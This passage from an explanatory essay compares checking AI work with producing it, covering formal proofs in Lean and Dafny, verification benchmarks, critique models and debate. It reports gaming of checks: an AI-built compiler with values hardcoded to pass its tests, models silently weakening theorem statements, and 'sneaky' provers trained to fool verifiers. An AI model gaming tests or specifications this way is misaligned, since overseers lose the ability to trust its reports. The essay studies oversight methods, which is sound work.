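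Turing machines, the simplified computers that Turing used in his proof, show how quickly the lengths can grow. Among standard machines with five internal states that start on an empty tape and eventually stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps, which an ordinary computer can easily repeat. Some machines with six states take more steps before stopping than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could check a record of such a run, so researchers had to use mathematical arguments that skip most of the steps to show that these machines stop.

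A customer can also avoid the problem by restricting what the solver may deliver. For example, a commenter notes that most websites don't let visitors post ordinary HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. The sites offer a simpler notation or a visual editor instead. Visitors can do less with these, but the site can check the result much more easily.

### Checking without a certificate

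Without a certificate, people usually have to read the solution, and they may not have time to read all of it. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. A referee who picks 100 steps at random and checks each perfectly has a 1% chance of finding the error. To have a 95% chance, the referee would have to check 9,500 steps.

Sampling works much better if errors are common. With 100 wrong steps in the proof, the same sample would include at least one of them about 64% of the time. So sampling is a reasonable way to estimate the general quality of a long piece of work, but a poor way to confirm that it contains no errors. A proof may need that confirmation, because one false step can ruin it. The PCP theorem shows that a proof can be rewritten so that any error shows up in many places, but ordinary proofs and programs don't have that form.

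How much the difficulty of checking matters depends on what the checking is for. A participant in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if the penalty for missing one were death. The opposing commenter replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud.

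Even a 1% chance of catching a flaw adds up over many proofs. If a solver hid one flaw in each of 100 such proofs, the referee would find at least one about 63% of the time. That might deter an employee who would be fired if caught. It is much less reassuring when a single missed flaw could do great damage, such as a security hole in a bank's software.

A checker who reads everything will still make mistakes. With one right answer in 100, even a checker that accepted every right answer and only 2% of the wrong ones let through mostly wrong answers. Suppose instead that the checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are right is

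$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.0095}{0.0590} \approx 16\%.$$

Out of 10,000 candidates, the checker accepts 95 right ones and 495 wrong ones. Even if it accepted all 100 right ones, only 17% of the accepted candidates would be right. To raise that share to 95%, the checker would have to accept only about 0.05% of the wrong ones, or one in 2,000.

A second checker with the same error rates would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 16% to 78% if the two checkers' mistakes were unrelated. If they made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. The calculation also assumes the checker's 5% error rate stays the same. If the solver learns what the checker accepts, more of its wrong candidates will pass, and the share from one checker will fall below 16%.

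### The cost of saying what one wants

Working out what to check for can take as much effort as solving the problem. Suppose a company outsources part of an app, and the contractor sends back a large amount of C code. The company wants to know whether the code does what it should and whether it has security holes. In principle, formal verification can answer both questions, but the company would first have to describe what it wants in a formal language. That may take as much work as writing the code, and the company may not understand what it wants well enough to describe it. Even if it could, a security expert would be suspicious of the assumptions behind the verification.

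This argument is stronger for some programs than for others. The specification for sorting has two conditions, and the company could reuse it for every sorting program it bought, including complicated, very fast ones. But much of an app's code records small decisions, such as what to do if a customer enters an expired card or loses the connection halfway through a payment. A complete specification would have to include those decisions, so it could easily be as long as the code. The company may not need a complete specification, though. The requirement "No customer can see another customer's messages" is much shorter than the app, and a proof of it would be worth having even if nobody specified the rest.

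AI may also reduce the work that formal verification takes. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reports Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring it into the mainstream, partly because language models make its notoriously difficult languages easier to use. That would help with writing the specification, but somebody at the company would still have to decide what the app should do and check that the specification matches.

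For some tasks, nobody knows how to write a specification. The discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* includes the example of a shopper who wants to know which fridge is best according to their long-term values. An AI system could prove that one fridge is best, but the proof would have to start from assumptions about the shopper's values, which the shopper might not be able to check.

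One participant objects that the shopper's difficulty has nothing to do with complexity classes. Some exactly stated problems take a computer too long, such as counting all the ways to make a large logical formula true, but the shopper has no exact problem to give the computer. If the shopper could write down a quickly computed formula that scored any fridge, a computer could easily find the best one by scoring them all. The objection seems right, and it means that faster computers or better certificates wouldn't help the shopper much. It also means that the fridge example isn't evidence about checking in the mathematical sense, though it may be a better guide to everyday requests than Sudoku.

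### What "easier" means

Much of the disagreement goes away once "easier" is defined. Suppose the solver and the checker face the same question, and the checker may use any evidence the solver can provide. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, points out that checking then can't be harder than solving, because the checker could ignore the evidence and repeat the solver's method.

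Her argument is correct, but it offers limited reassurance to people who check an AI system's work. They may be unable to carry out the system's method themselves, and the system may repeat its mistake if they run it again.

If the checker instead has to judge whatever arrives without any evidence, making an object with some property can be much easier than deciding whether a given object has it, as with semiprimes and programs that halt. People who think that checking is usually easier can accept this. The commenter with the pile of sand says there are "plenty of examples" where it isn't, and Wei gives some too, such as the untested diet.

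Another commenter suggests splitting the dispute into two claims, that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and that finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. The commenter thinks both are probably true, and neither conflicts with Wentworth's argument or the replies to it. Both sides can therefore agree that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once it has been found, that the absence of flaws is hard to confirm without a proof, and that a solver who supplies a short proof makes checking much easier. They still disagree about how much of the work people want from AI systems can come with that kind of evidence.

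## The view that solutions should come with machine-checked proofs

Some computer scientists want AI systems to deliver a formal proof with their work, so that a computer can check the work and nobody has to read it. A customer who orders a sorting program would write down the two conditions for sorting, and the AI would return the code with a proof that it meets both conditions on every possible list. The customer would only have to run a proof assistant on the proof. Computers have been able to check such proofs for decades, but writing them took so much work that very little software had them.

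### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Many programming languages give every value a type. The value 7 might have the type "whole number" and "hello" the type "text", and a type checker will reject a program that tries to divide "hello" by 7. Lean and Rocq, another proof assistant, extend this idea to mathematics. Every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value, or *term*, of that type:

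- A proof of "p and q" is a pair, made of a proof of p and a proof of q.
- A proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.
- A proof of "every number n has property P" is a function that takes any n and returns a proof that n has the property.

Checking a proof then means checking that a term has the type it should have. Here is a small theorem in Lean, where ∧ means "and":

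```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) :
    q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line takes any two propositions p and q, and a proof h that both are true. The second line is the claim, and the third is the proof. The *kernel*, the small part of Lean that checks whether each step is valid, computes the type of the third line from its parts. Since h is a pair, `h.left` is a proof of p and `h.right` is a proof of q. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements into a proof of both, in the order given. The third line therefore has the type q ∧ p, which matches the claim, so the kernel accepts it. If `h.left` came before `h.right`, the type would be p ∧ q and the kernel would reject the proof.

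A proof about all whole numbers can be just as short. The writer supplies a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for any n into a proof for n + 1. The kernel checks these two pieces once, and together they cover every number. For example, applying the function five times to the proof for 0 gives a proof for 5.

The terms for real programs can be very long, so people mostly write *tactics*, short commands that make Lean build the term. The programmer Adam Langley gives an example in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). He was writing a decoder for Zstandard, a compression format in which one type of block, called RLE, contains a single byte for the decoder to repeat. The decoder has to read the block's first byte, which is safe only if the block isn't empty. In C, reading from an empty block could do anything, and many newer languages would stop the program with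 an error. In Lean, Langley could prove in advance that the block always contains exactly one byte.

His proof is a single use of the tactic `simp`, which simplifies the claim using the definition of a block's size and the assumption that this block has the type RLE. The tactic also builds a term, which the kernel checks like any other. A bug in `simp` might stop it from finding a proof, but the kernel should still reject a wrong proof, whether it came from `simp` or an AI system.

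*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, traces this method to Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. Isabelle, a proof assistant from 1986, differs somewhat by treating theorems as a protected kind of data that only a small core of logical rules can create. In both designs, mistakes in most of the software can't cause a false theorem to be accepted.

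### Automatic solvers

Dafny and Verus, two of the languages in the vericoding benchmark, require less proof-writing. The programmer writes next to each function what must be true when it starts and what must be true when it finishes. The tool turns the code and these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For example, a function that returns the larger of a and b should never return a number smaller than either of them, so the solver searches for values of a and b that would make it do so. If the solver establishes that there are none, the function passes. For a loop, the programmer usually also has to supply a fact that stays true on every pass.

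This convenience has drawbacks. Langley says it is very easy to write something that makes a solver run for hours, and that frequent users of these languages develop a "sixth sense" for what the solver will manage. De Moura created Z3, a leading SMT solver, before he started Lean in 2013. According to slides that Lean's developers presented in June 2026, Z3 helped catch thousands of bugs at Microsoft, but proofs about whole programs broke after minor edits to the code.

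Users of Dafny also have to trust more software. The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must be correct for the check's result to be reliable. In Lean this includes a small kernel, but in Dafny it includes the solver and the translation into formulas, which the slides call "vast".

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura adds that a solver that only reports "pass" or "fail" gives an AI system nothing to learn from, whereas Lean shows after each step what is left to prove. This is plausible, but early results were better in the solver-based languages, Dafny and Verus. Bursuc and colleagues found that at least one of the models they tested succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and only 27% in Lean. They suggest that the models' training in Lean was mainly on mathematics, and point out that their setup showed the models Lean's feedback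 only five times per task. The mix of tasks also differed between languages. *AlgoVeri*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, provides a fairer test, using 77 classical algorithms with the same specifications in all three languages.

The two approaches are also becoming more alike. Lean now has a tactic called `grind` that borrows methods from SMT solvers but produces terms for the kernel to check. In preliminary results from the Lean slides, Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier inside Lean, was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

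### Why the solver need not be trusted

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best applications for language models, because it doesn't matter if they hallucinate. A sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again, so the model's unreliability only uses extra computing time. Kleppmann says he would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code, and that programmers could stop reading the generated code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

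Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-authored the vericoding benchmark, makes a similar argument in his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025). He compares the code and its proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. He says a 300-line Python program can check the proof, however long it is.

Tegmark would also like to avoid deploying the most powerful neural networks. Instead, people would use them to discover algorithms, which the networks would then write as verified programs. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. But a verified program needs a specification, and much of what networks can do doesn't have one. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a cat with which to prove that a program recognizes cats in photographs. In Tegmark's example of an algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station,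 the proof would also depend on assumptions about the rocket.

De Moura argues mainly that other checks are weak. He describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic built in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile large, widely used programs, but he says it contains fixed values that serve only to satisfy its tests. A system that tries hard enough can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without solving the problem. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data could also deliberately plant flaws that the tests miss.

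One of de Moura's examples is a library for encrypted connections whose running time depends slightly on the secret key, so that somebody who measures the time can learn about the key. Ordinary tests would pass because the library gives correct results, but an attempt to prove that the running time doesn't depend on the key would fail. De Moura also thinks that the checker shouldn't come from the company that sells the AI system, and that several groups should write kernels independently. Lean already has kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a disagreement between them would reveal a bug.

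De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", but this is true only if the specification is fixed and complete enough. The model that returned an empty list for "sort and remove duplicates" had a valid proof. In the encryption example, a proof can help with timing only if somebody has thought to include it in the specification. Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move to writing specifications, and considers this progress because it is much quicker than writing proofs by hand.

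The solver must also be unable to change the specification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models can "silently weaken theorem statements" to make them easier to prove. A user can prevent this by locking the statement before the model starts work, as Bursuc and colleagues did. The essay proposes then translating the program into machine code with a verified compiler, which is one that has itself been proved correct. The user would have to trust the specification and the proof checker, but not the AI system.

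### What proofs used to cost

The standard example of how much work these proofs take is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that other programs rely on. Kleppmann gives the figures for 2009: 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle and 20 person-years of work. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of work for each line of C. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the total at about 22 person-years, and notes that the proof does not cover some complex parts of an operating system, such as memory management, because they are outside the microkernel.

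The work took so long partly because the proof connects several descriptions of the system. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes an abstract specification, a more detailed one that a computer can run, and the C code. The proofs show that each of the last two *refines* the one before it, meaning it does only what the more abstract version allows. An engineer can then read the abstract specification and draw conclusions about the C code.

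Larger systems may need disproportionately long proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large projects in which the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement. Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. After the seL4 team added one feature to the microkernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. Kleppmann concludes that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that developers would have to pay for the proofs but often don't bear the cost of the bugs.

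AI has considerably reduced the effort these proofs take, at least for some projects. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a researcher describes asking Claude to prove that one step of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Claude produced a 7,800-line proof in about four days, whereas a comparable earlier proof had taken the researcher several months. The researcher wrote none of the new proof's code but explained the reasoning in plain language when Claude got stuck. Claude could also copy the method of the earlier proof, so the comparison somewhat favors Claude.

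Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to produce 39,000 lines of Lean about the safety checks in Move, a language for financial contracts. According to the Lean slides, the work took 27 working days, four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, it would have taken almost four years, but that comparison overstates the speedup because Sergey's project evidently needed much less work per line. Both researchers were experts, and nobody can know exactly how long the same work would have taken them without AI.

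Langley's account is useful because he describes himself as a beginner at proofs who had spent entire days on quite simple ones. His Zstandard decoder builds a table of states to interpret the compressed data. The official description of the format includes three sample tables, which he used as tests. He also wanted a proof that every table has the right size, that each symbol has the right number of states, that the decoder never jumps to a state that doesn't exist, and that for each symbol and each next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there. A fast decoder relies on all these properties, but in most languages a programmer could only state them in a comment.

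Several language models could prove these properties in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the allowance of a $20-a-month subscription, though they had to change his table-building code to make it easier to reason about. Langley doesn't claim this will work for everything. His decoder was ten times slower than the standard one, and when he had models try to prove that fast machine-level code was equivalent to Lean code, they succeeded only for tiny functions. He also suspects that the effort may grow too quickly in larger systems.

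### The conversion of zlib

De Moura's main evidence is a conversion of zlib, a compression library in C that a great many programs use. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit organization that develops Lean, ran an experiment in which Claude converted the library to Lean with little human guidance and no special training or tools for proving theorems. The result is called lean-zip. The work had four steps:

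1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression algorithm at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved important properties of the Lean version as theorems.
4. Work began on a faster version and a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one. This was unfinished when de Moura wrote about it in February 2026.

The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. In ordinary mathematical notation, for every sequence of bytes d smaller than a gigabyte and every compression level k,

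$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, k)) = d.$$

The level controls how aggressively the program compresses the data. The theorem also guarantees that the decompressor succeeds instead of reporting an error. No test suite could establish this, because there are 256<sup>100</sup> possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

De Moura explains that the size limit comes from the "fuel" in the proof, a maximum number of steps that makes it easy to show that a function stops, and not from compression itself. He expected a human engineer to remove the limit. By June, the fixed one-gigabyte limit had been replaced by a maximum output size that the user chooses, and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

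A much simpler pair of functions would satisfy a theorem of the same form. If `compress` and `decompress` both return their input unchanged, decompressing the output of `compress` always gives back the original. The theorem holds even though the files are no smaller, because it doesn't require `compress` to shrink them.

Requiring the output to always be shorter than the input can't fix this. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits but only 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 shorter ones, so a program that shortened every string would turn two of them into the same output, and no decompressor could restore both. A specification of *good* compression would have to describe the kinds of data people compress, which is much harder to put in a formula.

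The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed. It doesn't guarantee that other programs can read lean-zip's files, or that lean-zip handles damaged or malicious files safely. The tests in the second step give some evidence about compatibility, so they are still useful. For *who watches the watchers*, an AI agent later ran lean-zip more than 105 million times to look for bugs, and the ones it found were outside what the proofs covered.

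### A slow program as the specification of a fast one

The unfinished fourth step uses a method that de Moura recommends more widely. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. A person and an AI system write the slow program together. The AI system then writes the fast one and proves that both always give the same result.

For example, suppose someone wants the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The slow program starts at 0 and adds the numbers one at a time. The fast program calculates

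$$f(n) = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Both programs give 0 when n is 0. When n increases by 1, the slow program adds n + 1 to its previous total. The fast one does the same, because

$$f(n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = f(n) + (n+1).$$

The two programs start from the same value and always change by the same amount, so they agree for every n. For n = 1,000,000, the slow program needs a million additions and the fast one needs an addition, a multiplication and a division, but the user only has to understand the slow one.

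A slow program has an advantage over a list of conditions, because the user can run it and would notice immediately if, for example, a program for sorting and removing duplicates returned an empty list. Checking a fast program against a slow one works less well when many answers are acceptable. Two compressors may produce different files from the same data and both be right, so requiring the fast compressor to match the slow one exactly would rule out improvements. For an app full of small decisions, the slow program might also be nearly as long as the fast one.

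### Benchmarks of code with proofs

Several benchmarks measure how well AI models can write verified programs. The vericoding benchmark supplies the formal specification for each of its 12,504 tasks. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 tasks in Lean and can test writing the specification, the code and the proof separately or together. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, with 161 problems. The model must write a formal specification from an English description and prove that this specification is equivalent to a hidden one. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification.

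The first scores were very low, but they rose quickly. The CLEVER results in the table come from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026). The other results come from *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, which includes scores from earlier work.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Early result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proofs about programs | 4.9% | 100% |
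| AlgoVeri, in Lean | Proofs about classical algorithms | 5.2–18.2% for general models | 100% |
| NTP4VC | Proofs of conditions from existing verification projects | At most 3.0% | 99.5% |
| CLEVER | Specification, program and both proofs | 1 of 161 problems | 59 of 161 problems |

The 2026 results in the first three rows come from EasyProver, a system from Amazon Web Services that uses one of Anthropic's models without additional training. An AI agent splits a proof into parts and gives them to other agents, which can split their parts further. Each agent returns a finished proof, a counterexample or a partial result, but not a record of its failed attempts. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. A separate program then confirms that the statement hasn't changed and that the proof contains no placeholders.

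These scores count a task as solved if the system proves or disproves the statement. On NTP4VC, for example, EasyProver found 588 proofs and 9 refutations. This is a reasonable way to measure a prover, but refuting a statement doesn't verify a program. The early results counted only proofs, and the systems had different amounts of time and numbers of attempts, so the rows show the direction of progress better than its exact size.

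Writing the program as well as the proof is harder. *P$^{3}$* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74.6% of the VERINA tasks in this form when it planned the program and proof together, up from 68.8% with ordinary Lean tools. On CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues judged about half of the hidden specifications to be wrong, and the benchmark's creators agreed. They excluded only four problems, which had other defects, and let Claude prove programs correct against its own specifications. They counted success on 96.2% of the rest. That figure depends partly on the AI agents' judgment that the specifications were valid, though the researchers also inspected Claude's work.

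Most of these tasks are short, self-contained functions on familiar topics, and the models may have seen similar ones in training. The Amazon researchers therefore built a harder set, AEGIS, from programming puzzles. An AI agent writes a solution in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean. Another agent then writes claims about the program for EasyProver to prove. The programs use numbers of limited size, which adds work. For example, with unsigned 32-bit numbers, the formula n(n + 1)/2 fails at n = 65,536 because n(n + 1) no longer fits, even though the final answer would. With 30 minutes for each claim, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, including 84.1% of the claims about special cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts.

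A verified program can also be too slow to use. VERINA and AlgoVeri set no limits on running time, and *P$^{3}$* notes that models sometimes meet the specification with programs whose running time grows exponentially. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified programs for 52 out of 100 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran the contest's tests, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer, and Python's slowness may explain some of the failures.

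## The view that AI systems can help people check

A machine-checked proof needs a formal specification, and most of what people ask AI systems for doesn't have one. People still have to judge that work, and some researchers want other AI systems to help people do this. Leike argues for this using his example of the bug report, where confirming a bug takes much less work than finding it. If an AI system looks for flaws, people only have to confirm the ones it reports, so they can judge work that would be too much for them alone.

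In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can judge work on a level-one task without help, and on a level-two task with an assistant whose own work is at level one. Writing a large program might be at level two, because people can check each bug an assistant reports even though they can't find all the bugs themselves. If showing that a bug exists takes a complicated test, people may need another assistant to check the test, which puts the program at level three. Leike says it is hard to know when to trust an assistant whose work nobody can check directly. A system might also learn which tasks are beyond its supervisors and disregard what they asked for on those tasks.

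Leike thinks research is easier to judge than to produce. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay, he estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. But when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on only 77% of the decisions. They would have agreed on 62.5% if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong decision.

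### Critics

A *critique model*, or critic, is a language model that reads a solution and writes down what is wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained critics to comment on summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that the summaries' writers had planted to mislead them. Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws with the critiques, and suggests that the improvement may have been so large partly because the people weren't very careful.

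Measuring whether a critic helps is difficult if nobody knows which solutions are flawed. Leike's talk describes a test in which researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a real answer, then show each evaluator either the original or the copy. They can then compare how often evaluators find the flaw with and without the critic. An audience member objected that the alteration might leave other traces, so that evaluators would detect the tampering instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that avoiding this could be quite difficult.

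*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's tests of "critics", language models that review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a person to break working code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

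A bug report from an AI critic is stronger evidence than the absence of one. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models may detect flaws that they can't or don't describe in a critique.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the critic a reason to search hard for errors and the solver a chance to reply. Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

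In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about passports beforehand or hear every argument about both places. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

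Debate can also reduce a dispute about a long calculation to one step that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15.
2. Bob disputes the three. Alice divides them into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
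3. Bob disputes the two. Alice says that one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15.
4. Bob disputes the second of these. Alice has to name the prime, and says 15.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

The judge only had to check that Alice's numbers added up and test one number. Alice couldn't hide a wrong total, because at least one of its parts would have to be wrong too. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below a billion would take about 30 rounds.

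Irving and colleagues also worked out which problems debate could settle if both sides played perfectly. If Alice makes one statement and the judge then decides, debate can settle the problems in NP, with her statement as the certificate. If Bob may answer, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible answer. With more turns, the condition for Alice to win becomes

$$\exists a_1\, \forall b_1\, \exists a_2\, \forall b_2 \cdots\; H(q, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

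Here q is the question, the a's and b's are Alice's and Bob's statements, and H is a judge that runs in polynomial time. Alice must have a first statement such that, whatever Bob answers, she has a second, and so on, until the judge sides with her. If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs can solve the same problems, but their checker relies on random questions instead of an opponent.

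The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

The paper's one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could recognize a digit from a few pixels, and two AI systems tried to convince it by revealing pixels one at a time. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, whereas a debater who uses words can make things up.

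Later experiments held debates in words, with mixed results. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes several of them. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not make human judges more accurate when the judges had little time. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models trained only to be persuasive could help both human and model judges. Most of these experiments asked about a fictional story, and the debaters supported their answers with verified quotations. The debaters' advantage was access to the text, so the results may not carry over to debaters whose advantage is being more capable than the judge.

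### Flaws that neither side can find

In the dispute about primes, Bob had to know which half of the range contained the error. But when Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, using physics questions among others, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In *Debate update*, they call this the *obfuscated argument* problem.

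For example, suppose Alice claims that the product of two 1,000-digit primes is prime. She and Bob, the other debater, both know this is false, because a fast test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of her claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding a factor, which is practically impossible. If he guesses, he will probably dispute a true claim and lose.

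Leike replies that this case is manageable, because Bob could explain the fast test and the judge could accept it as evidence. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble either. They worry more about arguments that have no such shortcut, and they give a recipe for making them. Alice picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and supports her answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, if her answer is wrong, she will probably have assumed several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

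The judge can't simply reject every long argument in which Bob suspects a hidden error, because if Alice gives a correct argument with thousands of steps, a dishonest Bob can also say that it probably contains an error. Checking a few steps won't help much, since almost all the steps in a dishonest argument are correct too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. This shrinks the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class where a checker that may use random numbers reads a single certificate.

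### Two sets of rules against hidden flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give rules under which an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a program, this would mean documentation complete enough to answer every plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's calculation was short.

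Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate but no longer require Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each answer is.
2. Alice breaks her argument into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
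5. They continue with that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns more the further Bob's probability is from the truth, but she loses by the same amount if she gets the direction wrong. Suppose her answer is wrong because exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that her answer is wrong and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she earns

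$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Saying that 90% is too high also earns nothing on average. Bob has therefore defeated the argument without finding the flaw.

But Bob could say the same about a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true, Alice gains only 0.1 by pointing to one of them, even though Bob was completely wrong about her answer. The rules make up for this by raising the stakes in each round, which works only if the argument is *stable*. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being changed from true to false or the reverse, the chance that the conclusion changes must satisfy

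$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where ρ is a fairly small number. In an argument that needs all ten subclaims, making a random one false changes each with a chance of 1/10 but always destroys the conclusion, so ρ is at least 10. With 1,000 necessary subclaims it would be at least 1,000.

Arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before the claim failed, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. These rules therefore suit a review of the evidence on a drug better than they suit a long mathematical proof, which a single false step can invalidate.

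Alice may lose with a right answer unless she has a stable argument and knows whether each of her subclaims is true. Bob's defense against wrong answers works without stability, but only on average over many questions. He must also be able to do whatever Alice can do, and must use more computing power than she does. The bound on his work contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten, so Alice can split her argument into only a few parts at a time.

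The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper also had a hidden flaw, an incorrect definition of stability, which three of the six authors found and fixed.

### Training solutions to be easier to check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make the solutions themselves easier to check, using grade-school math problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answers, its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds for each one got worse at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. The researchers then trained two models against each other in a *prover-verifier game*:

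1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do.
3. The prover's new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

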